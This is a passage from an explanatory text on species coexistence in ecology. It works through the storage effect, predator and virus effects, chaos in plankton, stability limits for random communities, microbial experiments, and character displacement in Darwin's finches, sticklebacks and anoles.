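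Refuges are another possibility. Hutchinson thought that many lake algae might live mainly on the bottom or near the shore and multiply in open water only at times. Each species could then return after disappearing from the open water. But he did not think repeated reintroduction could explain why the same diatoms were regularly present in Linsley Pond.

Changing conditions can help a rare species recover if it keeps its gains from good years through the bad ones. In a community where a tenth of the individuals die each year and young ones replace them, a rare species might fill four times its share of the vacancies in a good year, so its population multiplies by 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. In a bad year it might fill a quarter of its share, so its population multiplies by 0.925. Over one good year and one bad one, it grows by about 20%. The common species cannot make similar gains in its own good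 years because it already holds nearly every place.

This mechanism, called the storage effect, depends on survival as well as changing conditions. If every individual died each year, the rare species would multiply by 4 and then by ¼, and so return to its original size. The survivors can be long-lived adults, seeds in soil or resting algae in mud.

### Two predators on one prey

Species can also cause these changes in conditions themselves. Armstrong and McGehee simulated two predators eating one prey species. The constants they chose give the predators the following growth rates per unit of time.

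| Prey density | Predator 1 | Predator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.5% | −6.1% |
| 100 | 0% | −1.1% |
| 250 | +2.5% | +13.8% |

Predator 1 needs a prey density of 100 to maintain its population, and predator 2 needs about 110. At a constant prey density, predator 1 would therefore exclude predator 2. But predator 1 eats only a little faster when prey become very abundant, so it cannot stop a growing prey population quickly. It later becomes numerous enough to reduce the prey sharply, then it declines too, and the cycle repeats.

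Suppose, for simplicity, that prey density is 50 for half the time and 250 for the other half. Predator 1 has no net growth over the cycle, while predator 2 grows by an average of 3.9%, so predator 2 can invade. Once predator 2 is common, it damps the cycles and prey density settles near 110, where predator 1 can grow by about 0.3%. In the simulation, all three species ended up in the same lasting cycle whichever predator arrived second.

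This coexistence requires both the cycles and the difference in the shape of the growth curves. If both predators' growth increased linearly with prey density, the average prey density over a cycle would equal the resident's break-even level, and the predator with the higher break-even level could not invade. External changes in the environment can also allow two species to coexist on one resource, as Armstrong and McGehee acknowledge by citing models from 1973 and 1974.

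In *Coexistence of cycling and dispersing consumer species*, Wilson and Abrams (2005) extended the model to space. They summarise the original condition as requiring that the more efficient consumer have the more curved response to food and that this response generate the cycles. About twenty years after the theory appeared, nobody had demonstrated this demanding combination in real organisms.

### Oscillations and chaos with several resources

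Scientific American's *Who Will Win?* describes laboratory competition between diatoms and green algae. The green algae win when silicon is scarce, and the diatoms win when phosphorus is scarce. Both survive when both nutrients are scarce, which is ordinary coexistence on two resources.

In *Biodiversity of plankton by species oscillations and chaos*, Huisman and Weissing (1999) found that populations in a model of this kind need not reach an equilibrium when there are three or more resources. Suppose species 1 is the best competitor for resource 1 but, when abundant, runs short of resource 2. Species 2 is the best competitor for resource 2, so it replaces species 1, but then runs short of resource 3. Species 3 takes over and runs short of resource 1, which lets species 1 return. The populations can also fluctuate chaotically, which means that the fluctuations never repeat exactly and that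 tiny differences in starting numbers eventually lead to very different population sizes.

These fluctuations allow many species to persist on a few resources. The theorem that limits the number of species to the number of resources applies only to populations of constant size, so it does not rule this out. In this rotation, a rare species can recover because the species that replaced it eventually creates conditions in which the rare species can grow again.

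How often this happens depends on the model. Kenitz, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *The paradox of the plankton*, ran sets of 1,000 simulations of plankton in a well-mixed box of water, and more than half of the solutions oscillated or were chaotic. But chaos required physiological differences between the species and a nutrient supply that increased as the nutrients in the water ran down, as it does when they diffuse upward from deeper water. A simulation that fluctuates does not necessarily keep more species than resources, so this result does not show how often fluctuations solve Hutchinson's puzzle.

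Adaptation may make it more common for more species than resources to coexist. In the model of Klauschies et al. (2016), where species could change their traits, this happened over a broad range of conditions. Trait changes made similar species more equal competitors while preserving differences between species that lived in different ways. Those differences could stabilise coexistence, whereas equality alone would only have slowed exclusion.

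Elisa Benincà, Jef Huisman and colleagues published evidence of chaos in living plankton in 2008. They kept a community from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank under constant external conditions and sampled it twice a week for more than 2,300 days. The numbers of several species varied by orders of magnitude, and the researchers could predict them only 15 to 30 days ahead. The experiment is good evidence that species can persist for years without approaching an equilibrium.

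The tank experiment is weaker evidence for Huisman and Weissing's explanation of how the species persist, because the tank also contained animals that ate the algae and animals that ate those animals. The University of Amsterdam (2009) describes later work by Benincà and Huisman in which two linked predator–prey systems rose and fell in opposite phase and could produce chaos. The fluctuations in the tank may therefore have come from predation as much as from competition for nutrients.

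### Predators and viruses that hold down the leader

Predators can let competitors coexist even without chaos. *Interactions of Tetrahymena pyriformis, Escherichia coli, Azotobacter vinelandii, and glucose* (Jost, Drake and colleagues, 1973) reports experiments on two bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh medium and loses old culture at a steady rate. When the bacteria competed for glucose without a predator, one displaced the other at every flow rate tested. When the researchers added *Tetrahymena*, a protozoan that eats both, the two bacteria coexisted.

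The researchers concluded that predation had circumvented Gause's principle. The protozoan was a second limiting factor alongside the glucose, so the result was consistent with the theorem. This explanation holds whether or not the populations keep fluctuating. When the protozoan had only one bacterial species to eat, both populations kept oscillating if the liquid flowed through quickly, but the oscillations died away if it flowed more slowly.

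A predator can help each bacterium recover. Suppose, for example, that the flow removes cells at a rate of 0.10 per hour. The stronger competitor, A, grows at 0.40 and loses 0.30 to the protozoan, so its numbers stay constant. A rare competitor, B, grows at only 0.30 on the same glucose, but it is harder to catch and loses only 0.10 to the protozoan, so it increases at 0.10 per hour.

If B took over, it would support fewer protozoa and leave less glucose. It might then grow at 0.13 per hour and lose 0.03 to the protozoa, while a few cells of A would grow at 0.20 and lose 0.09. After subtracting losses to the outflow, A would increase at 0.01 per hour, so each bacterium could grow when rare. If the protozoan caught both equally well, B would lose 0.30 while A was common and would decline faster than it otherwise might. Ecologists call it apparent competition when one prey species harms another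 by supporting a shared predator.

Viruses that infect only one kind of host can protect rare species more reliably, because they spread most easily when that host is abundant. Microbiologists call this "kill the winner". Sequencing of coastal seawater in 2023 showed that fast-growing bacteria were rare because viruses killed many of them, while slower-growing kinds that viruses killed less often were abundant. But viruses also make host numbers rise and fall sharply, which is dangerous for a small population. When Chi Xue and Nigel Goldenfeld added chance births and deaths to the original model in 2017, hosts and viruses died out one after another. Diversity persisted only when both could evolve and new types kept appearing.

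### Separation in space

A weaker competitor may survive if disturbances keep opening new patches and it reaches them first. For example, if disturbances clear patches at a rate of 0.10 per year and the stronger species colonises them at a rate of 0.20 per year, the stronger species will occupy half of the patches. A weaker species that loses every patch the stronger one enters can still increase when rare if it colonises more than twice as fast as the stronger one.

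Mattei, Soriano-Paños and Arenas (2026), in *Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations*, gave neither bacterium a built-in advantage in colonisation. Their model applies the Lotka–Volterra equations within each patch, and each species moves away faster once its competitor's density passes a threshold. In the simplest version, the two species have equal growth rates and carrying capacities, and both start in one patch next to an empty one. In one example, the competition coefficients are 1.1 for the effect on species 1 and 1.54 for that on species 2, so species 1 wins if neither moves.

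With a threshold of 0.8, species 2 flees when species 1 reaches 52% of its carrying capacity. Species 1 would flee only if species 2 reached 73%, which does not happen, so each species ends up with its own patch. With a threshold of 0.12, both species move and species 1 takes both patches. With a threshold of 1.8, neither species flees and species 2 dies out where it started.

On grids of up to 51 by 51 patches, the species often formed alternating rings, and the weaker one sometimes became more abundant because it reached the empty patches first. Coexistence required a sharp response to competitors and little random movement, since random movement brings the stronger species into the weaker one's patches.

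This coexistence can last indefinitely in the model, but a lost species cannot recover. Both coefficients are above 1, so founder control operates inside each patch. If species 1 filled every patch, a few members of species 2 would decline wherever they went. The coexistence cycle in Edmunds and colleagues' flour-beetle model has a similar limitation. In both models, species can persist together without meeting the growth-when-rare test, provided they start with suitable numbers and no large disturbance removes one.

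### Feeding on different ages

*Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (Girel and Richard, 2026) analyses two consumers that share one resource but use its age groups differently. New members of the resource arrive at a constant rate, like seeds carried by the wind. Both consumers can persist at a stable equilibrium if the ages they use differ enough and each can invade when the other is established.

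Young and old members of the resource then act somewhat like two foods, although every old member was once young. If one consumer eats only the young and the other only the old, the first reduces the second's food, but the second does not affect the first's, because the supply of young is constant. The second consumer survives only if enough of the young escape the first. Age differences among the consumers do not have the same effect, and earlier models that included them allowed coexistence only at exact parameter values.

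### Watching a rare species return

One species' share of a culture may fall even as the culture approaches coexistence. *Bacterial adenine cross-feeding stems from a purine salvage bottleneck* describes a mutant of *E. coli* that cannot make purines, which are components of DNA, and grows on adenine released by another bacterium, *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*. The *E. coli* also release acids that *R. palustris* can eat. In one set of cultures, the share of *E. coli* fell from 68% to about 3% by the time growth stopped.

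The experimenters ran an "invasion-from-rare" test to find out whether such a fall would end in exclusion. They started cultures with different proportions of the two bacteria and looked for a share of *E. coli* that would stay constant. This balance is stable only if the share of *E. coli* rises when it starts lower and falls when it starts higher. The experimenters concluded that the exchange of purines supports coexistence, which the fall from 68% alone could not have shown.

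## Communities of many competing species

Two species coexist stably in the competition equations if each can increase from low numbers while the other is common. In a larger community, a rare species competes with all the others at once, so how it fares against each one alone may not predict whether it can increase.

### The interaction matrix

The generalized Lotka–Volterra model gives each of S species its own equation. For species i,

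dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ(1 − (Nᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼNⱼ)/Kᵢ),

where the sum Σ runs over every other species j, and αᵢⱼ is the effect of one individual of species j on species i. The coefficients form a square table called the interaction matrix, like the one Vandermeer drew up for his four protozoa. Each row lists the effects on one species. A positive coefficient means harm and a negative one means help, so a predator and its prey have coefficients of opposite sign.

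Four species have 12 interspecific competition coefficients, ten have 90 and 48 have 2,256. Ecologists struggle to measure even two of them precisely, so theorists often choose the whole matrix of coefficients at random and study what usually happens.

### Does an equilibrium exist, and is it stable?

At an equilibrium with every species present, the crowding on each species equals its carrying capacity. This gives one linear equation per species, and the equilibrium exists only if every population size in the solution is positive.

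Three species may be unable to coexist even when any two of them can. Suppose each has a carrying capacity of 1,000. Species 1 and 2 have competition coefficients of 0.1 on each other and 0.6 on species 3, which has a coefficient of 0.3 on each of them. Any two of the three coexist stably. But species 1 and 2 together settle at 909 each, and their combined effect on species 3 equals that of 0.6 × 1,818 = 1,091 of its own members. This exceeds its carrying capacity, so species 3 can invade either of them alone but not both together. Solving the linear equilibrium equations for all three gives species 3 a population of −135, so the three have no equilibrium together.

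An equilibrium can exist but be unstable, as in founder control. Theorists test stability with the community matrix, which lists how a small increase in each species near the equilibrium changes the growth of every species, including itself. The real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. If all of them are negative, the equilibrium is stable, and every small disturbance dies away, with or without oscillations.

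Each combination of present and absent species can have its own equilibrium, so ten species have up to 1,024 equilibria, though many of these require negative population sizes. *Statistics of extinction and survival in Lotka-Volterra systems* argues that a typical equilibrium attracts the populations from some directions and repels them in others. A community may therefore approach one equilibrium, stay near it for a while, and then move toward another.

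### Three species in a circle

May and Leonard (1975) described a community of three competitors in which species 2 excludes species 1, species 3 excludes species 2, and species 1 excludes species 3, so no species excludes both of the others.

Let each of the three species have a K of 1,000 and an r of 1 a year. In every pair, a is the effect of the winner on the loser, and b is the effect of the loser on the winner. The winner excludes the loser if a is above 1 and b is below 1. The three species also have an equilibrium together, with each at 1,000/(1 + a + b). This equilibrium is stable if a + b is below 2 and unstable if it is above 2.

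With a = 1.3 and b = 0.5, all three species settle at about 357, although no two of them could coexist without the third. Each species suppresses the one that would otherwise eliminate the third.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, the three species have an equilibrium at about 313 each, but any disturbance grows into widening swings. When species 1 is near its carrying capacity, species 2 grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and species 3 declines at 0.5. Species 3 therefore falls further during this period than species 2 has to climb, and later takes longer to recover. Each species dominates for about 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times as long as the one before it. If species 1 dominates for 20 years, the next periods last about 33, 56 and 93 years. May and Leonard described such oscillations as bounded in size but "ever increasing" in cycle time. When a + b is exactly 2, the model also has regular cycles.

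Real populations could not continue this way. In 20 years at that rate, species 3 would shrink by a factor of 22,000, which would leave less than one individual from a starting population of 1,000. Once species 3 is gone, no remaining species can exclude species 2, and species 2 excludes species 1. A single species then survives, but which one depends on which species dies out first.

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues observed this sequence in *E. coli* in 2002. A colicin-producing strain killed a sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer because making the toxin slowed the producer's growth. In a mixed flask the sensitive strain died out first, and the resistant strain then displaced the producer. All three persisted on an agar surface, where cells competed mainly with their neighbours.

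Each pair of species has the same winner in both numerical cases, but the populations of all three species settle to steady levels in only one. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) use this model to show that with three species, knowing which species can invade each single-species state is not enough to classify what happens when all three are present.

### May's limit on random communities

Ecologists had long believed that communities with more species and more interactions were more stable. Gardner and Ashby cast doubt on this with computer studies of randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May worked out what happens when the number of species is large. He showed that a random community is almost certainly stable if

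σ√(SC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger than d. S is the number of species, and C is the connectance, which Jacquet and colleagues (2016) define as the probability that any two species interact. σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths in the community matrix, and d is the strength of self-limitation, the rate at which each species would return to equilibrium if the others did not respond.

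When d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the left side is 0.5 × √3 = 0.87 for 30 species, so the community should be stable. For 50 species it is 0.5 × √5 = 1.12, so the community should be unstable. The limit is 40 species, but it would be 160 if the interactions were half as strong.

The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. About SC other species affect each species, some helping it and some harming it, so their combined effect grows with the square root of their number.

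May's result assumes that the interactions are independent of one another and average zero, that every species limits itself equally, and that an equilibrium with all species present exists. It also covers only small disturbances. An unstable community may lose a few species and then stabilize, or it may keep fluctuating, as happens in some plankton models.

Stability also depends on how the interactions are arranged. May noted from Gardner and Ashby's computations that communities of 12 species with 15% connectance had almost no chance of being stable. Arranging the species in three separate groups of four, with 45% connectance within each group, raised the chance to 35%. Large natural communities are therefore consistent with May's mathematics, but they cannot be random in the way he assumed.

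### How competition changes the limit

May's communities contain every type of interaction. Allesina and Tang calculated in a 2011 preprint that if every species affects every other, half the pairs are predator and prey, a quarter are competitors and a quarter are mutualists, which help each other. The published version, *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012), derives separate limits for each type.

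The table gives the largest stable community when C is 0.1 and d is twice σ, as in the example above. In the simulations, this was the largest number of species at which at least half of 1,000 random matrices were stable.

| Type of interaction | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 302 | 314 |
| Random, all types | 40 | 50 |
| Competition only | 15 | 17 |
| Competition and mutualism | 14 | 17 |
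| Mutualism only | 15 | 16 |

A community of competitors loses stability at about a third of the size of a random one because of the feedback within each pair. When one competitor becomes more common, its rival declines, which frees the first to grow further. In a predator–prey pair, an increase in the prey is followed by an increase in the predator, which pushes the prey back down.

For interactions that average zero, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) lists a formula that includes this feedback:

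σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d,

where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair. In Allesina and Tang's calculations, ρ is −0.64 for predators and prey, which multiplies the possible number of species by about 7.6. It is +0.64 for the mixture of competition and mutualism. Competition alone needs a longer formula, because its effects do not average zero.

The shape of the distribution also matters. For a given σ, Allesina and Tang found that having many weak interactions and a few strong ones helps to stabilise competitive communities but destabilises predator–prey communities. This contradicted the common belief that weak interactions stabilise food webs. Like May, they assumed that the equilibrium exists, so a competitive community below the limit may still be impossible because its equilibrium would require a negative population.

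### Letting competition choose the species

Another approach is to start with a pool of species and use the equations to find which survive. Bunin (2016), in *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities*, used random competition coefficients and found three kinds of behaviour, which physicists call phases.

In the first phase, the populations always reach the same equilibrium, whatever their starting numbers. Some species usually die out along the way and cannot reinvade. In the second phase, the community has many possible end states, and which species it contains depends on its history, though some communities never settle. In the third phase, populations grow without bound because they help each other too much. Bunin thought the equations probably break down there.

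When all carrying capacities are equal, the first phase gives way to the second at

s√S = √2/(1 + γ).

Here s is the standard deviation of the competition coefficients, S is the number of species in the pool, and γ is the correlation between αᵢⱼ and αⱼᵢ. When s is 0.1, the boundary is at 200 species if the two coefficients are unrelated (γ = 0) and at 50 if they are always equal (γ = 1). *Demographic noise in complex ecological communities* (2022) gives the same boundary.

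Bunin's equations imply that half the pool survives at the boundary when γ = 0. A pool of 200 species with s = 0.1 then has 100 survivors, and 0.1 × √100 = 1, which is May's limit applied to the survivors' competition coefficients. Extinctions keep the community below this limit until the pool becomes too large or its coefficients too varied.

*Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019) shows simulations on either side of the boundary, using 100 species and an average coefficient of only 0.04. When the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.1, the populations settle down, but at 0.2 they fluctuate irregularly, sometimes seeming to approach an equilibrium before moving away. If the two species in every pair affect each other equally, this chaos disappears, although the populations may still have many possible end states.

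These boundaries are sharp only for very large pools. *Generating-functional analysis of random Lotka-Volterra systems* (2024) notes that a given finite community may settle at a single equilibrium beyond the boundary, or grow without bound in the region predicted to be stable. Bunin's predictions for the structure of surviving communities nevertheless agreed well with simulations of pools as small as 15 species, of which six or seven might survive.

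The survivors tend to have higher carrying capacities than the pool as a whole and to face less competition, especially between two abundant species. When Bunin replaced the survivors' coefficients with new random draws from the pool, only some of the species persisted. Adler and colleagues' estimates for plants probably reflect a similar selection.

### Random disturbance

*Coexistence and extinction in stochastic Lotka–Volterra systems with Volterra–Lyapunov stable interactions* (Ramirez Osorio, 2026) adds random environmental disturbance to the generalized model. Disturbance lowers long-run growth even if good and bad years seem to balance. For example, a population that grows by half one year and shrinks by half the next ends up at 75% of its original size. In the model, this reduction equals half the variance of the random changes in growth, so a species with an r of 0.10 a year and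 a variance of 0.06 has a long-run r of 0.07.

To test for coexistence, he corrects every species' r in this way, leaves the crowding effects unchanged, and solves the linear equations again. All species persist if and only if every number in the solution is positive, and these numbers are then their long-run averages. If the test fails, there is exactly one equilibrium that no missing species can invade. The species present at that equilibrium survive, and the others decline at rates that can be calculated from it, except in borderline cases where a missing species' rate is exactly zero.

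Disturbance can increase the number of surviving species. In Ramirez Osorio's example of a food web, moderate disturbance of the top predator allows an intermediate species to survive. Something similar can happen among competitors. In the first three-species example, species 1 and 2 together exclude species 3. If all three have an r of 0.10 and disturbance lowers only species 1's long-run r to 0.07, species 1 stops growing at a crowding of 700 instead of 1,000. All three then persist, with average abundances of about 577, 910 and 108.

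The theorem requires self-limitation to be strong enough compared with the effects between species. For two competitors, this means α₁₂α₂₁ is below 1, which rules out founder control. The theorem does not cover competition in a circle when the swings grow, but it does cover the stable case. The model has no storage effect because random changes in growth are the same whether a species is crowded or not. Disturbance can help a species in this model only by changing the average numbers of other species, such as its predators or competitors.

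### Testing the theory with bacteria

In *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* (2022), Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues, including Bunin, tested the predicted phases with communities of up to 48 bacterial species. They changed the number of species and strengthened the interactions by raising the nutrient concentration.

With few species and weak interactions, all the bacteria coexisted at steady numbers. As the number of species or the strength of their interactions increased, some species died out while the rest remained steady. With further increases, the populations kept fluctuating. The first two outcomes belong to Bunin's single-equilibrium phase, and the fluctuations belong to the second phase.

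The changes came in the order the theory predicts. This is good evidence that ecologists can predict how a community behaves from the number of species and the general strength of their interactions, without estimating every coefficient. It is weaker evidence for the equations themselves, because other models of competition could produce the same order.

In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Jonathan Friedman, Logan Higgins and Gore (2017) tested whether competition between pairs of species predicts which species survive together in larger communities. They studied up to eight species of soil bacteria, and predicted that a species would survive in a community if it could coexist in pairs with each of the other survivors. This rule predicted survival in three-species cultures with about 90% accuracy. To reach similar accuracy for seven or eight species,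 they also needed the results of the three-species cultures.

In 2018, Hugo Fort used published experiments on algae, plants, protozoa and other organisms to test how well the Lotka–Volterra competition equations predict yields. With coefficients estimated from pairs of species, the equations predicted most yields in larger mixtures reasonably well for the majority of 33 experimental treatments.

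For *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities* (2023), Chang-Yu Chang, Alvaro Sanchez and colleagues took bacteria from 12 communities in which the species coexisted stably and grew them in pairs under the same conditions. The most common outcome was that one species excluded the other. The species also formed a strong hierarchy. If species A beat B and B beat C, A usually beat C too, so circular competition does not explain the coexistence.

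The design of Chang's experiment partly explains why its result conflicts with Friedman's. Chang's team tested only species already known to coexist, so every time one species excluded another in a pair, it counted against predictions from pairs. The experiment could not show how often such predictions correctly identify a species that will die out.

Under the equations, two species can coexist in a larger community even if one excludes the other when they are alone, so exclusions in pairs do not prove that the equations are wrong. Suppose species A, B and C each have a carrying capacity of 1,000. A has an effect of 1.2 on B, and B has an effect of 0.5 on A, so A excludes B when the two are alone. C and A each have an effect of 0.7 on the other. C has an effect of 0.2 on B, and B has an effect of 0.5 on C. All three then settle at a stable equilibrium of 500 A, 300 B and 500 C. B persists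 because C reduces A enough to make room for B and has little direct effect on B.

This works because A and C can coexist. If A excluded every other species in pairwise competition, then under the equations no small group of newcomers could invade A at its carrying capacity. Real bacteria might still invade together if one species released food that another needed, or removed a toxin. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by measuring all the competition coefficients in two-species cultures, then adding a few cells of B to an established culture of A and C. If B grew when the coefficients predicted a decline, a third species must have changed how the other two interacted.

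## How competitors come to differ: character displacement and niche shifts

The competition coefficients in these models are constants, but competition can cause a species to evolve to be less like its rivals. Brown and Wilson (1956), in *Character displacement*, described a pattern that suggests this has happened. Two closely related species with overlapping ranges look much alike where each lives alone, but are easy to tell apart where they live together. The difference may be in form, behaviour, physiology or ecology, and they assumed it was genetic. They did not claim to have discovered the pattern, and Rice and Pfennig (2007), in *Character displacement*, point out that Darwin had already written about "divergence of character".

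Ecologists now also use "character displacement" for the process behind the pattern. *An invasive species drives rapid evolution in a native* (2014) describes a process in which competition first causes two species to diverge, and the divergence then allows them to coexist. Evidence that competition caused the divergence does not necessarily show that the divergence allows coexistence.

The same pattern can arise without evolution. Individuals may change their behaviour within their own lifetimes, as Gause's *Paramecium* perhaps did when two species kept together fed at different depths. Or the species may have differed before they met. If two medium-beaked bird species cannot share an island but a large-beaked and a small-beaked species can, every island with two species will have dissimilar ones, even though no beak has changed. Ecologists call this ecological sorting, and it results from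 competitive exclusion, which character displacement may prevent.

### How selection lowers a competition coefficient

Suppose two bird species eat seeds, and a graph of how much each eats of every seed size is a bell curve. Both curves have a standard deviation of w, and their averages are a distance d apart. If seeds of every size are equally abundant and renew equally fast, MacArthur's method of calculating coefficients from diets gives

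α₁₂ = α₂₁ = e^(−d²/4w²).

The coefficient is 1 when the diets are identical, 0.78 when d equals w, and 0.37 when d is twice w.

The members of population 2 whose diets differ most from population 1's lose the least food to it, so they tend to leave more offspring. If beak size affects diet and offspring inherit it, the average beak size changes, d increases and α falls. Breeders predict R, the change in the average over one generation, with the equation R = h²S. The selection differential, S, is the average of the parents that survive to breed minus the average of the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on to their offspring.

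Selection for a different diet requires the rival to harm some individuals more than others. If it harms every member of population 2 equally, for example by trampling nests at random, the population may disappear without any such selection. Shifting away from the rival's foods lowers α₂₁, but it may also lower K₂ if the alternative foods are scarce or less nutritious.

### The race between adaptation and exclusion

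Suppose K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 800, and the diets are 0.65w apart, so both competition coefficients are 0.9. Population 2 then declines when rare. It can grow when rare only if α₂₁ is below 0.8, which requires the diets to be more than about 0.95w apart.

If 100 members of population 2 live among population 1 at its carrying capacity and their average diet shifts by 0.003w a year, it takes about a century for their diet to differ enough from population 1's for population 2 to start growing. By then about 53 of them are left. If their diet shifts a tenth as fast, population 2 falls below one individual before it can start growing. The faster rate also fails if K₂ is 600 instead of 800, since population 2 then declines faster and has further to evolve because α₂₁ must fall below 0.6.

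A real population is less likely to evolve fast enough to avoid extinction than this calculation suggests. As it shrinks, it loses genetic variation, which slows its response to selection, and chance deaths can eliminate it. Population 1 is unlikely to evolve away from it, because a rare competitor takes too little of population 1's food to cause much selection. Germain, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Moving Character Displacement beyond Characters Using Contemporary Coexistence Theory*, use the term evolutionary rescue for cases where evolution reverses a decline toward extinction.

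### Limiting similarity

In 1959 Hutchinson noticed that the feeding parts of related species living together often differed in size by a ratio of about 1.3, and he suggested that this might be roughly the smallest difference that allows coexistence. In 1967 MacArthur and Levins tried to derive this limit from the competition equations. They called it limiting similarity and expressed it as d/w, the spacing between niches divided by their width. Two bird species that eat seeds averaging 10 and 13 millimetres, each with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, have a d/w of 1.5.

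They asked when a third species could fit between two others. If neighbouring species are d apart and compete with coefficient α, the outer two are 2d apart, and their coefficient is α⁴ because the distance is squared in the formula. With equal carrying capacities, each of the outer species settles at K/(1 + α⁴). The middle species can then grow when rare if

2α/(1 + α⁴) < 1.

This requires α to be below about 0.544, and so d/w to be above 1.56.

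That minimum depends on the model's assumptions. If the middle species has a carrying capacity 10% higher than its neighbours', it needs a spacing of only 1.32w, and if its capacity is 10% lower, it needs 1.73w. Two species with equal capacities can coexist at any spacing above zero if there is no third competitor. Peter Abrams and Claus Rueffler concluded in 2009 that there is no absolute limit to similarity, because some range of death rates always allows a species to coexist with its competitor. Real species also differ along many dimensions, and their resource use need not follow bell curves of equal width. Later research also rejected Hutchinson's ratio as a universal rule.

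### The ghost of competition past

If character displacement reduces competition, an experimenter who removes one species today may find that the other hardly responds. Competition may once have been severe enough to make the species diverge, but the result would be the same if they had never competed. In 1980 Connell, whose barnacle experiments had shown competition in progress, objected to explanations that relied on this "ghost of competition past". He wanted evidence that species had diverged, that competition was the cause, and that the difference was genetic.

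In 1992 the evolutionary biologists Dolph Schluter and J. D. McPhail proposed six criteria for demonstrating character displacement. Chance must be an unlikely explanation for the pattern of differences between the species, and the differences must be genetic. They must have evolved rather than resulted from ecological sorting, and they must affect which resources the species use. Places where the species live together must otherwise resemble places where they live apart, and there must be evidence that similar individuals compete. A comparison of museum specimens may satisfy only the first criterion, but researchers can meet more of them by watching what happens after two species come into contact.

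### Darwin's finches on Daphne Major

Such an opportunity arose on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of 0.34 square kilometres. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) describes 33 years of research there on the medium ground finch, *Geospiza fortis*. In late 1982, two females and three males of the large ground finch, *G. magnirostris*, established a breeding population on the island. The large finch weighs about 30 grams, compared with 18 for the medium finch, and mainly eats *Tribulus* seeds, which are encased in hard, woody tissue.

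Medium finches with large beaks can open these seed cases, but on average they take three times as long as large finches, and the smallest medium finches never try. Large finches compete with medium finches both by eating the seeds (exploitative competition) and by keeping them away from feeding sites (interference competition).

The large finch population peaked at about 354 in 2003. Only 16 millimetres of rain fell that year and 25 the next, and neither species bred. Medium finches declined from about 235 at the start of 2004 to 83 in 2005, and large finches from about 150 to 13. The researchers examined 68 dead birds and found every stomach empty.

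Grant and Grant compared this drought with one in 1977, when large finches only visited the island. The selection differentials are in standard deviations of beak size, and negative values mean smaller-beaked birds survived better.

| | 1977 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 24 mm | 25 mm |
| Large finches present | 2 to 14 visitors | About 150 residents |
| Selection differential, males / females | +0.80 / +0.74 | −1.02 / −0.92 |
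| Medium finches surviving, males / females | 45% / 42% | 34% / 54% |

In 1977, large-beaked medium finches survived better because they could open *Tribulus* once small seeds became scarce, but by 2004 the two species together had used up most of the *Tribulus* seeds. The next generation of medium finches had beaks 0.70 standard deviations smaller than the generation before selection. The breeder's equation had predicted a fall of 0.66 to 1.00, so most of the change was probably genetic.

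*A beak size locus in Darwin's finches facilitated character displacement* (2016) found that a region of the genome containing the gene *HMGA2* contributed to the change. Genotypes associated with large beaks had a selection coefficient of 0.59, so their fitness was roughly 41% of that of the favoured genotypes. The two variants had diverged early in the history of Darwin's finches, so selection on Daphne could act on existing variation and did not depend on a new mutation.

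This is strong evidence for rapid evolution and good evidence that competition caused it. But it comes from one island and a comparison of two droughts. The year before the 2004 selection was even drier, which gave the birds longer to use up the seeds, and Grant and Grant did not measure the food supply directly. They called for replicated experiments to establish the role of competition. The result also does not show that evolution saved the medium finches from exclusion, since the drought nearly eliminated their competitor.

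### Sticklebacks in divided ponds

Schluter (1994) replicated the first encounter between competitors in experimental ponds. Some small lakes in British Columbia contain two species of threespine stickleback that have diverged since the end of the last ice age, within about 13,000 years. The limnetic species is slender and eats plankton, while the benthic species is larger and deeper-bodied and eats invertebrates on the bottom. Lakes with a single species usually contain fish of intermediate form.

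Schluter took intermediate fish from one lake and bred some of them with limnetics and some with benthics to produce a wider range of forms. He divided each of two ponds in half and put 1,800 of these fish on each side. Then he added 1,200 limnetics to one side of each pond, chosen at random, and compared growth after three months.

Fish of every form grew at similar rates without limnetics, but when limnetics were present, the fish most like them grew more slowly than the others. Schluter's regression slopes imply that the average cross with a limnetic parent grew about 4% less than the average cross with a benthic parent in one pond, and about 8% less in the other. He found no overall effect on survival. He calculated that if fitness is proportional to growth, even the weaker effect could produce the present difference between the two species in about 500 generations.

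The experiment directly tested how competition can cause divergence, but it covered only one generation, so it measured selection rather than evolution. It also used only two ponds, each divided in half. Adding limnetics increased the total number of fish as well. Schluter argued that this did not undermine the test because theory had predicted which individuals would suffer most, but general crowding could also affect some forms more than others.

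Food probably explains only part of the differences between lakes. *Experimental test of predation's effect on divergent selection during character displacement* (Rundle, Vamosi and Schluter, 2003) describes a pond experiment that varied both competition and predation. Schluter (2010) later reviewed the pond experiments in *Resource Competition and Coevolution in Sticklebacks* and concluded that both competition for resources and natural enemies had contributed to the divergence.

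### Lizards on Florida islands

The native green anole, *Anolis carolinensis*, was the only anole in the southeastern United States until the Cuban brown anole, *A. sagrei*, invaded. *Rapid evolution of a native species following invasion by a congener* (Stuart, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on small islands in a Florida lagoon, which provided the replicates that the finch study lacked. In 1995 the researchers paired six islands by size and tossed a coin to decide which island in each pair would receive brown anoles. By August, green anoles on the three islands with brown anoles were perching higher than those on the other three.

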